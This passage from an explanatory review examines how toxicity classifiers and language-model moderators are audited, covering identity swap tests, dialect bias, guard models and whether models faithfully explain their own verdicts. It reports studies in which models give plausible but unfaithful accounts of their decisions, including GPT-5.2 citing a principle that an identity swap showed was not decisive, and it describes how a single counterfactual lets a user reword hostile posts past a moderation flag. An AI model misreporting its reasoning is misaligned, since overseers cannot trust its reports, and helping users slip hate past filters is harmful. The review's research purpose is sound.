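4. Have people judge it. A rewrite is usable if it is fluent, no longer refers to the group, deserves the same label and stays reasonably close in meaning.

They compared this with substituting words from a keyword list, which replaced Islamic terms with Christian ones, "gay" with "straight" and "transgender" with "cisgender". On 200 comments about Islam, 84.5 percent of the substitutions were usable, compared with 62.3 percent of the rewrites and 33 percent of the edits that only deleted the keywords. Substitution had no advantage on the other topics, but the researchers tried it on only 20 comments for each.

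| Topic | Usable rewrites | Average score change | Usable substitutions | Average score change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sexual orientation | 48 of 99 | −0.25 | 10 of 20 | −0.28 |
| Transgender people | 36 of 99 | −0.10 | 7 of 20 | −0.15 |
| Judaism | 48 of 95 | −0.11 | 10 of 20 | −0.04 |
| Islam | 55 of 94 | −0.15 | 16 of 20 | −0.05 |

The score changes cover only the usable texts. A negative number means Perspective gave the new version a lower toxicity score. All the averages are negative, which suggests that mentioning these groups raised the scores of harmless comments.

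For the two religions, the rewrites lowered the score two to three times as much as the substitutions did. Fryer and colleagues suspect that Perspective treated any mention of religion as somewhat toxic. Replacing Islam with Christianity could not reveal this, because the comment was still about religion. Substitution failed for a different reason in comments about transgender people. Writers usually just say "athletes" when they mean athletes who are not transgender, so a comment about "cisgender athletes" still alludes to transgender people.

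These comparisons are suggestive at best. Fryer and colleagues say the samples for each topic are too small for firm conclusions, and each method's average covers only the comments it handled successfully. The rewrites also change more than the group. One replaces the Muslim Brotherhood, Saudi Arabia and Qatar with "Democrats, Republicans, Supreme court", so any change in the score may be due to the new subject. Another turns a comment about Muslim women and headscarves into one about Jewish men and yarmulkes, which reads naturally but changes the sex as well as the religion.

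The ranking caused part of the low yield. When the judges rejected the top-ranked rewrite, one of the researchers found a plausible one further down the list in just over half of the cases. Counting those would have raised the success rate across the four topics to 75 percent. A newer language model would probably do better still.

The results date from June 2022, and Perspective may have changed since then. Jigsaw stopped accepting new requests for access after February 2026, so only people who already have access can repeat the test before the service closes in December.

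In a more recent and broader audit, *Lost in Moderation*, Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues (2025) sent more than five million queries to moderation services from OpenAI, Amazon, Microsoft, Google and Jigsaw. They found that the services often relied on identity terms such as "black" to predict hate speech, so this reliance is not limited to Perspective or to classifiers that researchers train for experiments. All five services also let through too much hate expressed in coded language, especially against LGBTQIA+ people.

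### The objection that a group is not a separate part

A swap test assumes that one can change the group and keep everything else the same. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann (2020), in *What's Sex Got to Do With Fair Machine Learning?*, argue that social groups cannot be changed in this way. They criticize the causal graph, in particular its assumption of modularity, which is that one can alter any one mechanism in the graph without disturbing the others. Pearl's do(C = c′) depends on modularity because the operation replaces one equation and keeps the rest.

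Hu and Kohler-Hausmann start with religion. Sunday Mass, papal infallibility and belief in the resurrection are part of what makes Catholicism what it is, and they call such features constitutive. Someone who drew a causal graph with arrows from "Catholic" to these features, then asked what effect being Catholic has when they are held fixed, would be mistakenly treating them as effects of Catholicism. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann compare constitutive features to the atoms in a water molecule. Removing a hydrogen atom does not show what water does without hydrogen, because what remains is no longer water.

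Hu and Kohler-Hausmann make the same argument about sex, using a case from the University of California, Berkeley. In the 1970s, its graduate school accepted 44 percent of male applicants and 35 percent of female applicants. The gap vanished within departments and arose overall because women applied more often to the competitive ones. A causal analyst would treat the choice of department as a mediator and hold it fixed to find the direct effect of sex. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann reply that the expectation that men do mathematics and women do not is part of what sex means as a social status. In a world without that expectation, sex would be a different category, and we could learn little from its effects there about discrimination in our world.

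Hu and Kohler-Hausmann use the example of attached earlobes to show why they think this matters morally. An admissions officer who rejected people with attached earlobes would be acting irrationally, and perhaps unkindly, but this would not be discrimination in the usual sense, because nothing else in society depends on a person's earlobes. Sex discrimination is a distinct wrong because of the social patterns that the causal analyst tries to hold fixed. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann therefore want researchers to first diagram what constitutes the group, and only then debate which treatment of it is unfair.

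Kasirzadeh and Smart (2021), in *The Use and Misuse of Counterfactuals in Ethical Machine Learning*, ask what theory of race would make sense of a sentence such as "If Nora had not been Latina, she would have received the loan." They consider three:

- On the biological view, race is an inherited trait like hair texture. One can imagine changing it by itself, but the view is scientifically outdated.
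- Sceptics hold that races do not exist, so there is nothing to change.
- Constructivists hold that history and power created racial categories. Nora's race is then bound up with her position in society, and one cannot change it and keep her circumstances the same.

The counterfactual thus seems to need the one theory that few scholars would defend. Kasirzadeh and Smart add that "the same person with a different race" is vague, since many versions of Nora are possible and people with different experiences will disagree about which is most similar to the real one. They think social categories often cannot be manipulated this way at all. For researchers who still use such counterfactuals, they list ten assumptions to state in advance, including which theory of the category is in use, who was consulted about it and what counts as similar.

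### What the test of a word can establish

Garg and colleagues had already replied to an earlier version of this objection by pointing out that they change words in a text, not any person's identity. Submitting two sentences to a classifier and reading their scores, 0.81 and 0.34, doesn't require a theory of religion.

Hu and Kohler-Hausmann accept that one could tell a decision-maker that a candidate is Catholic but rejects papal infallibility, and observe what happens. But they deny that the result isolates the effect of Catholicism. They also think that researchers usually misinterpret audit studies, in which employers receive matching applications from people of different groups. So an auditor can safely report that the classifier scores a particular sentence higher with "Muslim" than with "Christian", but the swap doesn't establish the much larger claim about how the classifier treats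 Muslims, all else being equal.

Even the modest claim requires judgements about the groups. Somebody has to decide whether to compare "Jewish" with "Christian", as a religion, or with "Irish", as an ethnicity, and whether the headscarf should change along with the word "Muslim". Most importantly, the scores alone cannot show whether they should be equal. "That's so gay" is an insult because of how people have treated gay men and women, and Hu and Kohler-Hausmann say a causal graph leaves out this kind of social meaning. Their objection has practical consequences for moderation in the asymmetric cases.

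These judgements are easy for an ordinary sentence that names a group in passing. Almost everyone would agree that a complaint about traffic should get the same score whatever its author's religion, and a line or two is enough to state the theory that Kasirzadeh and Smart demand. The reply is strong in such cases, but it weakens as the identity becomes less tied to any particular word.

### Targets and speakers the text does not name

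Hateful posts often avoid naming their target. *Lost in Moderation* gives an example, from a research dataset, that links people's worth to the amount of melanin in their skin without mentioning a race or using a slur. Such a post contains no listed term, so Φ(x) is empty and the post is left out of the average gap. A classifier could miss all hate of this kind and still pass the swap test perfectly.

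A language model can sometimes change an indirect reference, as LaMDA did with the headscarves. But if the insult consists entirely of the reference to skin colour, removing that reference also removes the hate, so the two versions should get different scores.

The same words containing a reclaimed slur may be friendly from a member of the group and abusive from anyone else. Most posts don't state who is writing, and Perspective never received that information, so it had to give both posts the same score. No edit to the text can test whether a classifier handles this difference properly.

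In their review of Perspective, Hartmann and colleagues recommend that its successors accept information about the speaker, the target and the conversation. An auditor could then change the speaker's recorded identity without changing the post. They acknowledge that this would require storing sensitive data about the people most exposed to abuse. Such a test would also weaken Garg's reply, because the auditor would be changing a description of a person and would need to say which other details about that person should change too.

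### Dialect

The hardest case is African American English (AAE), a variety of English with its own grammar and vocabulary that many Black Americans speak. According to *Lost in Moderation*, Sap and colleagues reported in 2019 that surface features of AAE were more strongly associated with hate-speech labels than features of what they called White-aligned English. In their review, Hartmann and colleagues list AAE among the kinds of language that Perspective flagged disproportionately, and note that researchers had found the same pattern in academic classifiers.

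A swap test can miss dialect bias. In an invented example, a Black woman writes a harmless post in African American English that mentions her race, and a classifier scores it 0.70. Replacing "Black" with "white" lowers the score to 0.68, but rewriting the original post in standard English lowers it to 0.30. An auditor who tested only the identity term would find a gap of 0.02 and conclude that the classifier was fair. HateCheck's tests showed no systematic bias against particular groups in Perspective, but they did not cover dialect.

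Translating the post is the obvious alternative, but no single word carries a dialect, and a translation can change the meaning. In AAE, "They be blocking this road" means that they do it habitually. "They are blocking this road" keeps most of the words but loses that meaning. "They usually block this road" preserves it but sounds more formal. If the score falls, the cause could be the dialect, the tone or the change in meaning. Translating into AAE is riskier, because a language model may produce a caricature. Developers have used Perspective to filter training text for language models, and Hartmann and colleagues explain that this removes AAE disproportionately, so the models may have learned the dialect less well.

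The philosophical objection is also stronger here. Speaking AAE is arguably part of belonging to a community, as attending Sunday Mass is part of being Catholic, even though many Black Americans do not speak it. A causal graph could treat dialect as a mediator, with the author's race influencing her dialect and her dialect influencing the score. But if we hold dialect fixed when asking how the classifier treats her race, we set aside much of what it can detect of her race.

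An auditor can avoid counterfactuals by comparing error rates. She would collect harmless posts in both dialects and measure what share of each the classifier flags, without translating any post or claiming to know what its author would otherwise have written. A difference in the rates does not prove that dialect caused it, because the posts may also differ in topic. The comparison also depends on people judging correctly which posts are harmless, and annotators who don't know a dialect may mistake a friendly post for a hostile one. If the training labels and the audit labels contain the same mistake, the classifier will appear accurate.

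## Can a language model explain its own moderation verdict?

When the moderator is a prompted language model, an auditor can ask it why it flagged a post. This self-explanation takes one extra query and is in plain English, but it may be plausible without being faithful to how the model reached its verdict.

Suppose such a model scored the invented complaint about traffic at 0.81 and explained that "sick of" sounded hostile. Researchers check such explanations in two ways. First, they ask the model for the smallest edit that would have changed its verdict, then submit the edited text in a fresh session. If the model proposes replacing "sick" with "tired", the edited post scores 0.62 and is still flagged, so the model's answer was wrong. Second, they show the explanation to a reader, who predicts the verdict on a changed text. A reader who blamed the tone would expect the version with "Christian"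 to be flagged too, but it scores only 0.34.

The main experiments with these tests used tasks such as estimating incomes and judging film reviews, so their results apply to moderation only by analogy.

### Why the session must be fresh

Dehghanighobadi, Fischer and Zafar (2025), in *Can LLMs Explain Themselves Counterfactually?*, tested seven models with 7 to 70 billion parameters on six datasets. Each model answered a question and tried to rewrite the input so that its answer would change to a given target. It then answered the rewritten question twice, once in a fresh session and once with the earlier conversation still in its context. For two of the models, the table gives the percentage of edits that led to the target answer.

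| Task | Llama 3.3 70B, fresh session | Llama, same conversation | Mistral Small 24B, fresh session | Mistral, same conversation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | 94 | 86 | 98 | 99 |
| Decisions about loans, treatment and so on | 90 | 77 | 84 | 90 |
| Sentiment of financial tweets | 88 | 71 | 82 | 100 |
| Logical relation between two sentences | 87 | 69 | 84 | 98 |
| Income from census data | 67 | 99 | 53 | 99 |
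| School mathematics | 13 | 61 | 0 | 86 |

On the mathematics problems, none of Mistral's edits worked in a fresh session, but 86 percent seemed to work in the same conversation. That conversation contains the target number, so the model can repeat it without solving the problem. In one case, a Llama model had to change a problem about the weight of a care package so that the answer would be 25. The correct answer to the new version was 22, and the model answered 26 in a fresh session. A platform that asked its moderation model "Would you have passed this version?" in the same conversation could be misled in the same way.

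Mathematics is especially hard because the edit has to produce one particular number, whereas a moderation edit only has to remove a flag. Judging the tone of a review is closer to moderation, and the edits usually worked on that task.

Dehghanighobadi and colleagues tested a smaller and a larger model from each of three families. In fresh sessions, the larger model produced successful edits more often in 12 of the 18 comparisons, although they write that the smaller models tended to succeed more often.

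### Edits that work and edits that are small

A model can change almost any verdict by rewriting the whole text. For the woman in the traffic jam, it could generate "Have a lovely day, everyone", which would have passed but explains nothing about her own post. To know whether an edit is larger than necessary, one has to find the smallest edit that works, and a sentence has too many possible variations to try them all.

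In *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries*, Mayne, Kearns and colleagues (2025) avoided this problem by using descriptions with only two to four features. In the income task, a language model used a person's age and education to judge whether they earned more than $50,000. The researchers collected the model's verdicts on all 1,920 combinations of 80 ages and 24 education levels, so they could look up the nearest person with the opposite verdict. The other two tasks concerned house prices and heart disease.

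They measured how far an edit overshot by its excess distance,

excess = d(x, x′) − d(x, x*),

where x is the original, x′ is the model's edit and x* is the nearest input with the opposite verdict. The distance d runs from 0 to 1, so an excess of 0.50 means that the edit went too far by half the span of the data.

When the seven models were free to choose any edit, nearly all their edits changed their verdicts, but most were far too large. Every edit by OpenAI's o3 changed its verdict, but the average excess was 0.16 for income, 0.42 for house prices and 0.50 for heart disease. When asked what would make a house worth more than $1.5 million, o3 chose the largest house available, with five bedrooms, four bathrooms, four floors and 10,000 square feet, in 46 percent of cases.

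When the researchers asked for the smallest edit that would change the verdict, the models often made edits that were too small. In the income task, the share of edits that changed the verdict fell from 97 to 36 percent on average. The edits that worked were close to the smallest possible, with an average excess of 0.01 to 0.02 for o3. But across all models and tasks, only 14.9 percent of the edits were exactly the smallest possible.

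Mayne and colleagues examined three possible causes of the failures. Unstable verdicts were not the main cause for Llama 3.3 70B, since 91.4 percent of its failed edits failed under all 50 rewordings of the income question. An inability to compare distances could explain some failures by weaker models, but o3 picked the closest of four options in all 1,000 trials. The remaining possibility was that the models could not predict their own verdicts. In 30 samples of its written reasoning, DeepSeek-R1 70B never explicitly tried to predict its verdicts, and it often reasoned about the boundary as if it belonged to another model. Instructing it to predict its own verdict on each candidate edit raised its success rate only from 21.4 to 23.3 percent.

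### Larger models and film reviews

Kalyvas, Filandrianos and colleagues (2026) report a more favourable result in *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs*. They asked ten Llama and Qwen models, with 1 to 72 billion parameters, to make minimal changes that would reverse their own verdicts. The models judged film reviews in one task and decided whether one sentence follows from another in the other. The table gives the share of edits that reversed the verdict, averaged over three ways of asking.

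| Task | Model family | Smallest model | Largest model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | Llama | 4% | 89% |
| Film reviews | Qwen | 12% | 87% |
| Sentence pairs | Llama | 20% | 89% |
| Sentence pairs | Qwen | 51% | 94% |

Each doubling of a model's size was associated with a gain of about 12 percentage points, but Mayne and colleagues saw no clear relationship between a model's general ability and its performance. The two findings are compatible because the smallest model in their 2025 experiments had 27 billion parameters, and most of the improvement in the film reviews came below that size.

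The large models probably did so much better here than when Mayne and colleagues asked them for minimal edits because the task and the measure were different. Model size does not explain the gap, since Llama 3.3 70B succeeded with only 15 percent of its minimal edits for house prices, while Llama 3.1 70B, which is the same size, succeeded with 82 percent for film reviews when asked directly. Replacing "dull" with "engaging" moves a review well past the boundary between negative and positive, whereas adding 500 square feet to a house may not be enough. Kalyvas and colleagues also measured only how much of the original text survived, which does not show whether a smaller edit would have worked. In the example they print, the model replaces every criticism in a sentence about a film, though replacing one might have been enough.

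A language model used for moderation could probably turn a hateful post into one it would accept. But an author who wants to know which phrase got her post flagged needs an edit that only just changes the verdict, and the models failed to find such edits.

Kalyvas and colleagues also tried asking each model to list the words responsible for its verdict before editing the text. The edits then usually left more of the text alone and more often changed words that human annotators had marked as important. With Qwen 32B on film reviews, the share of changes that fell on such words rose from 43 to 60 percent, but the share of edits that reversed the verdict fell from 92 to 82 percent. Across all models and both tasks, edits reversed the verdict almost equally often with the list (63 percent) and without it (62 percent), so asking for reasons first made the explanations more plausible but not more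 faithful.

### Predicting verdicts from explanations

A model's explanation of its verdict in words may be useful even if the model can't identify exactly where its decision boundary lies. A reader who learns that a model puts great weight on age can better predict its verdict on an older patient without knowing the age at which the verdict changes.

Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, measured how much better such guesses become. A model judges a case and explains its answer. A second model, acting as the reader, sees the case, the answer and a similar case, and predicts the first model's verdict on the similar one. It does this once without the explanation and once with it. If A₀ and A₁ are the reader's accuracies without and with the explanation, the normalised gain is

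gain = (A₁ − A₀) / (1 − A₀).

The gain is the share of the possible improvement in the reader's accuracy that the explanation produces. For example, if the explanation raises accuracy from 70 to 79 percent, the gain is 0.09 / 0.30, or 30 percent. The gain is negative if the explanation makes the reader's predictions worse.

The researchers tested the self-explanations of 18 models on 7,000 pairs of similar cases from seven datasets. Most of the datasets covered health or business, and one contained moral dilemmas. Except in the dilemmas, the second case in each pair was a real entry that differed from the first in one or two features, rather than an invented edit. Five language models, some of them from the same 18, served as readers. On average, every model's explanations helped the readers, with gains of 11.0 to 36.5 percent. In absolute terms, the readers' accuracy rose by 3.8 to 10.8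 percentage points.

These results are compatible with the earlier ones on self-written edits because the two tests have different standards for success. An edit that stops just short of the boundary fails completely, while an explanation counts as helpful if it improves a few predictions in every hundred. The newer study also used newer models, but that can't fully explain the difference, since even Qwen 3 0.6B, a very small model, wrote explanations that helped the readers.

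Some explanations were also bad despite the average gain. For 5 to 15 percent of the pairs, depending on the model, all five readers predicted the wrong verdict after seeing the explanation. In one such pair, GPT-5.2 had to decide whether a car should continue straight and kill four men or swerve and kill four women. It chose to continue, citing the principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers exchanged the men and the women, it chose to swerve. This identity swap took one query and showed that the stated principle was not decisive.

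Such cases do not show that models generally conceal social bias. In the income task, misleading explanations were more common when the two people differed in education or occupation, but not when they differed in race, sex or age. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* interprets this as a sign that models struggle to put the relevant reasoning into words. Still, the gain was only 6.0 percent for the moral dilemmas, compared with 42.8 percent for diagnosing diabetes. Moderation also involves contested judgements about groups and harm, so the lower figure may be the better guide to what to expect there.

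### Does a model know itself better than an outsider does?

Any sensible explanation might help a reader, even one from a model that didn't give the verdict. To test this, Mayne, Kang and colleagues replaced each self-explanation with one from a model of another family that had given the same answer. The gain fell by 1.7 to 4.3 percentage points. For the GPT-5 family, it was 35.9 percent with the models' own explanations and 31.7 percent with other models' explanations. The researchers conclude that models have some privileged access to their own decision-making. But other models' explanations produced about nine tenths of the gain, so most of the benefit did not require such access.

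Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would This Change Your Answer?*, found no privileged access. They started from unexpected behaviour in language models' responses to ordinary prompts. For example, in 26 of 30 attempts, Gemma 3 27B misstated the range of a random-number function whose inputs were called "max" and "min". When an investigating program renamed the inputs "a" and "b", the error appeared in only 1 of 30 attempts. Experiments like this produce questions with known answers, such as "Would renaming the inputs change your answer?" They counted the correct answer as yes if the edit changed the behaviour's frequency by at least 50 percentage points, and as no if it changed the frequency by at most 15.

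They then trained two models, Qwen3-8B and Llama 3.1 8B, to answer such questions. One version of each model was trained on data about itself, and another on data about the other model. After the same training, neither model predicted its own behaviour better than the other model did. A model that could observe something about itself that outsiders cannot should have had an advantage.

The two studies differ in task, model and measure, but the most important difference may be how much information the outside model had about the target. In *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, the outside model was given the target's answer to the case but no record of its other verdicts. In the other study, the outside model had learned from many experiments on the target. If a model's advantage comes from information about its own usual behavior, an outside model could learn that information too, so the advantage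 would appear in the first study and disappear in the second. The second study also tested only small models and measured yes-or-no predictions instead of written explanations. A better comparison would give the outside model a long record of the target's verdicts before asking it for an explanation.

Training made Qwen3-8B and Qwen3.5-397B substantially better at predicting their own behavior, including on kinds of questions not seen in training. They came close to Claude Opus 4.8, which had only read the conversation, but did not clearly surpass it. Training them to write open-ended explanations worked less well. The explanations helped weak readers but misled strong ones, because they contained confident, specific claims that were often false. Three tools that interpret a network's internal activity did not improve Opus's predictions.

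Karvonen and colleagues point out that anyone who can query a model can edit the text and see how the verdict changes, instead of asking the model about the edit. For a platform, a self-explanation is therefore most useful as a suggestion of what to test. If the model's explanation cites the phrase "sick of", the platform can test it with one query by replacing that phrase.

### Reasoning that a guard model doesn't need

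Guard models moderate chatbot conversations by screening users' prompts and the chatbot's replies. Some write out their reasoning before the verdict, which makes them slower but seems to explain the verdict without a separate explanation method.

Na (2026), in *Do Safety Guardrails Need to Reason?*, tested whether this reasoning improves accuracy. The training data came from GuardReasoner, an earlier guard model, and contained 127,465 examples with both verdicts and written reasoning. Na trained one version of Llama 3.2 1B to write the reasoning and then the verdict, and another to give only the verdict, keeping everything else the same. The tests covered harmful prompts, harmful replies and refusals.

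| Model | Average F1 with reasoning | Average F1 without reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 81.35 | 81.42 |
| T5-base | 72.97 | 80.02 |
| LeanGuard, an encoder | not applicable | 82.90 |

LeanGuard, which has 395 million parameters and cannot write any reasoning, scored slightly higher than the released 1-billion-parameter version of GuardReasoner (82.05) with about a hundredth of the computation. With a threshold that flagged only 1 percent of harmless texts, LeanGuard caught 44.8 percent of harmful ones, while GuardReasoner caught 10.1 percent. Na attributes this difference to GuardReasoner's scores clustering near 0 and 1.

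The comparison shows that a guard model can reach this accuracy without written reasoning, but not that the reasoning is unfaithful when a model does write it. The two versions of Llama are separate models after training and could reach similar accuracy in different ways. To judge whether one version's written reasoning is faithful, we have to experiment on that version.

Na offers two more pieces of evidence that the reasoning comes after the decision. First, when the model wrote its reasoning again, the majority verdict changed for only 5.08 percent of inputs. Second, a simple classifier trained to read the verdict from the model's internal state at the end of the reasoning could already detect it near the beginning. The classifier's confidence that the text was harmful was about 0.67 at both points.

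Neither test settles whether the verdict depends on the written reasoning. The verdict would also be stable if the model wrote much the same reasoning every time and relied on it. And even if a likely verdict can be read early, the later text may still affect the final one. A more direct experiment would be to replace the reasoning with an argument for the opposite verdict and check whether the model's verdict changes to match.

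A reason written after the decision can still be correct. Someone who pulls her hand off a hot stove explains the movement afterwards, and is right that the heat caused it. One could check a guard model's stated reason by editing the feature it names and seeing whether the verdict changes. Na reports no such test and limits the main claim to accuracy and robustness. Na suggests that written reasoning may improve accuracy for policies with several steps or interacting rules, which current benchmarks seldom include.

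### A guard model that marks words

A platform that needs explanations but can't generate written reasoning for every text can train a small guard model to mark words instead. *A Lightweight Explainable Guardrail for Prompt Safety* (Islam and Surdeanu, 2026) presents one such model, called LEG. Its encoder passes a representation of the prompt to two output layers. One classifies the prompt as safe or unsafe, and the other marks the words that justify that classification.

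The training examples for the second layer came from GPT-4o-mini, which answered two leading questions about each prompt:

1. Why is this prompt considered safe, and which words show it?
2. Why is this prompt considered unsafe, and which words show it?

Language models tend to accept whatever a question assumes. Islam and Surdeanu therefore used GPT-4o-mini's answers only if it agreed with the correct assumption and rejected the false one. They then kept the words that appeared in both answers.

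Marking words did not reduce accuracy. The largest version, with 304 million parameters, scored 87.5 on prompts from the same collection as its training data, compared with 87.4 for a baseline of the same size. On ToxicChat, a collection it had not trained on, it scored 70.0, compared with 61.2 for the baseline.

The marked words, however, are GPT-4o-mini's reasons for the correct label, not a record of what led LEG to its own verdict. The quantity that training minimises makes this clear:

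L = L_verdict / (2σ₁²) + L_words / (2σ₂²) + log σ₁ + log σ₂.

The first term penalises wrong verdicts, the second penalises wrongly marked words, and σ₁ and σ₂ set the balance between them. No term measures whether the verdict depends on the marked words. The shared encoder makes this dependence likely but doesn't guarantee it. Islam and Surdeanu report that the explanations were faithful in a separate evaluation. An auditor can check a particular prompt by replacing the marked words and seeing whether the verdict changes.

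The marks could still help people find mistakes. If LEG flagged the harmless question "How to kill a computer process?" and marked "kill", a moderator would see the mistake immediately. A flag with no alarming word marked would also be worth checking.

### Explanations that start from the verdict

Hive, a company that sells moderation models, offers an explanation service that receives the classifier's label and score as input. The service has to explain the label it is given, much as GPT-4o-mini had to answer a question that assumed a prompt was unsafe. A language model in that position may produce a reason for the label even if the label is wrong, which makes it hard for the explanation to reveal a wrong verdict.

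The explanation also can't show what the classifier relied on if the service receives only the post, the label and the score. Suppose one classifier gives the traffic complaint 0.81 because of the word "Muslim", and another gives it 0.81 because of "sick of". The service would receive the same inputs in both cases, so it would have no basis for explaining them differently. Its explanation could describe what a reader might object to in the post, but would not be evidence about the classifier.

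A customer could test such a service by submitting harmless posts with a false "hate speech" label and a high score. If the service's explanations identify the label as false, they can help to catch mistakes. If the service justifies every false label as fluently as the true ones, a persuasive explanation is not evidence that the flag was right.

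## Do the explanations help moderators and the people they moderate?

An explanation can be accurate about the classifier and still be useless to its reader. Defenders of counterfactual edits think edits avoid this problem because, unlike a list of word scores, they give people something to act on.

### The argument from loans

Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017) made the best-known case for this view in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*. In their example, a bank refuses a loan to someone with an income of £30,000 and tells her that £45,000 would have been enough. She now knows that her income was decisive. If the bank recorded it wrongly, she has grounds to contest the refusal. Otherwise, she knows what income to aim for before she applies again. If she were instead given a score of −0.4 for income, she would learn that it counted against her but not how much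 more she needs to earn.

The bank also benefits, because it can give the explanation in one sentence, without describing a network with millions of parameters, and reveals little about its trade secrets or its other customers. Wachter and colleagues therefore wanted organisations to explain all automated decisions this way, including favourable ones. They thought this did not require a causal model of the applicant's life, although they conceded that a pay rise might come with a new career, which could also affect the next decision.

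### Appealing, rewording and evading

When a platform removes a post, it already has the exact text, so the author has no false record to correct, as a refused loan applicant might. If the flag was a mistake, the fault usually lies in how the classifier responded to the text. Huang and Grote (2026), in *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability*, doubt that counterfactuals help people much in contesting any kind of automated decision. They argue that a person contesting a decision needs enough information to demand that someone revoke it, and that a counterfactual often fails to expose the underlying error. They distinguish contesting a decision from recourse, which means finding out what to change to get a better decision next time.

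In the invented complaint about traffic, the edit that changes the author's religion gives her an argument for an appeal, while the one that replaces "sick of" with "stuck in" shows her only how to reword the post. The platform has an obvious reason to show her the second edit. Huang and Grote propose letting people test a limited number of their own counterfactuals, which would let her try changing the religion herself. She would also need somewhere to present the result, but *AppealMod* (2023) notes that most appeal systems give users no space to explain their behaviour.

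Recourse also works differently for posts than for loans. A borrower who earns more becomes a safer customer, as the bank wanted, but a user who rewords a post may either remove what broke the rule or express the same message without being flagged. Suppose someone who wrote "Muslims are blocking the road again and I hate every one of them" learns that replacing "hate" with "have had it with" lifts the flag. He can then publish the same hostility unflagged. Wachter and colleagues expected that limiting the number of counterfactuals would make such gaming harder, but in this case a single counterfactual is enough to show him how to avoid the flag.

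In *RECAST*, Wright, Shaikh and colleagues (2021) found evidence of a related problem among ordinary users. Their tool highlights words that contribute to a toxicity score, suggests alternatives and updates the score as the user edits. In two large user evaluations, it was highly effective at helping people lower the score. But when people wrote to satisfy the classifier rather than their own judgement, human readers could find the result more toxic than text that others had edited without such guidance. So an edit that removes a flag is not necessarily a good one to recommend to a writer.

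Many users would welcome any explanation. Wright and colleagues surveyed 100 American crowdworkers, and among those who had had a post removed, 52 percent said they often or always received feedback when a person removed it, compared with 36 percent when the removal was automated. *Who Should Set the Standards?* (2025) cites a survey of 907 Reddit users with removed posts, in which 37 percent did not understand why their post was removed and only 18 percent thought the removal appropriate. Users who had received an explanation were more likely to consider the decision fair, which is a good reason for platforms to explain removals but not evidence that the explanations were faithful.

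### What moderators saw in three experiments

An explanation might help a moderator decide whether a post breaks the rules more accurately, more quickly or with less distress. *Towards Conceptualization of "Fair Explanation"* (Nguyen, Xu and colleagues, 2023) and *BiasX* (Zhang, Nanduri and colleagues, 2023) tested this with crowdworkers acting as moderators. *Explainability and Hate Speech* (Calabrese, Neves and colleagues, 2024) used professional moderators from Snapchat.

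| Experiment | Participants | Posts per person | Explanations | Where the explanations came from |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nguyen and colleagues | 283 crowdworkers | 12 | highlighted words or an edited tweet | LIME, or researchers' edits that the classifier passed |
| Zhang and colleagues | 454 crowdworkers | 30 | a sentence about the implied prejudice | experts or GPT-3.5, reading the post |
| Calabrese and colleagues | 25 professionals | 2,400 | the policy rule, or tagged phrases | human annotations |

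Only the first experiment tested explanations of a classifier's verdicts. The explanations in the other two gave reasons why a post might be hateful or harmless, so they could be judged for accuracy about the post but not for faithfulness to a classifier. Any gain in those two experiments shows that good reasons help moderators, but not whether a classifier's actual reasons would help them.

### Highlighted words against edited tweets

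Nguyen and colleagues fine-tuned RoBERTa to detect anti-Asian hate speech related to COVID-19. From the tweets the classifier flagged with the least confidence, they selected six hateful tweets and six harmless ones. Each participant saw the tweets either alone, with LIME's highlights, or each paired with an edited version that the classifier no longer flagged. One edit changed "chinese virus" to "corona virus".

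The researchers wrote the edits by hand because Polyjuice's edits made little sense and ChatGPT's strayed too far from the original tweets. They wrote two edited versions of each tweet and used one that the classifier did not flag. They dropped a thirteenth tweet, "Shut up. Taiwan is not China", because the classifier still flagged both versions.

Participants rated their negative feelings before and after the task on six scales from one to five. The total rose by an average of 3.42 points without explanations and 1.70 with highlights. Nguyen and colleagues suggest that people could look at a few highlighted words without taking in the whole insult. An edit has the opposite effect, since it gives the reader a second version of the tweet to read.

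The edited tweets seem to have upset Asian participants more than others. Their negative feelings rose by 4.11 points, compared with 1.74 for other participants, although they finished faster (257 seconds against 349). Nguyen and colleagues warn that a platform could save money by assigning such work to moderators from the targeted group, harming those moderators' well-being.

The experiment also measured whether participants agreed more strongly with three negative statements about Asian countries after the task than before it. Agreement rose by an average of 0.19 points on a five-point scale when participants saw edits and by 0.10 when they saw no explanations. Two of the three statements criticise the Chinese government, so the measure may partly reflect political opinion rather than prejudice.

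The results are weakest on accuracy. Participants with highlights classified 47.6 percent of the tweets correctly, and those with edits 46.5 percent. Calling every tweet hateful would have scored 50 percent. Nguyen and colleagues report the difference as statistically significant, with an effect of 0.34 standard deviations, but the averages and standard deviations they print imply only about 0.10, so some of these figures must be wrong. They report no significant gain in accuracy over seeing the tweets alone. Five measures and three conditions give 15 comparisons, even before dividing the participants by race, and about one of them would be significant at the usual level by chance alone. The p-values for the main results lie between 0.01 and 0.05, so the findings need repeating.

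Still, the experiment shows how an explanation can be accurate but unhelpful. When the researchers deleted the hashtag "#ChineseVirus" from one abusive tweet about Chinese people and left the insults in place, the classifier stopped flagging it. That edit correctly shows that the flag depended on the hashtag, which is useful to an engineer. But a moderator might conclude that the insults were acceptable, and Nguyen and colleagues think this may explain the rise in agreement with the negative statements. There was more reason to consider the edits faithful to the classifier than LIME's highlights, because the classifier had scored each edit, yet the highlights did better on most of the measures.

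### Spelling out the implied prejudice

Zhang and colleagues wanted to slow moderators down so they would notice prejudice that a post implies without stating it. Of the 30 posts in the study, ten were easy, ten were subtly toxic, and ten were harmless but looked toxic. The last two sets came from posts that a classifier had got wrong. One group of participants saw no explanation, and another saw only the name of the targeted group. The other two groups saw a sentence describing the stereotype or explaining why the post was harmless, written either by the researchers or by OpenAI's language model GPT-3.5.

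The researchers' explanations raised accuracy by 7.2 percentage points on the subtly toxic posts, by 7.7 points on the harmless posts that looked toxic, and by 4.7 points overall. These explanations were always right, so they also revealed the correct answer. Participants who read them still judged only 64.1 percent of the subtly toxic posts correctly, which suggests that many did not accept the explanations.

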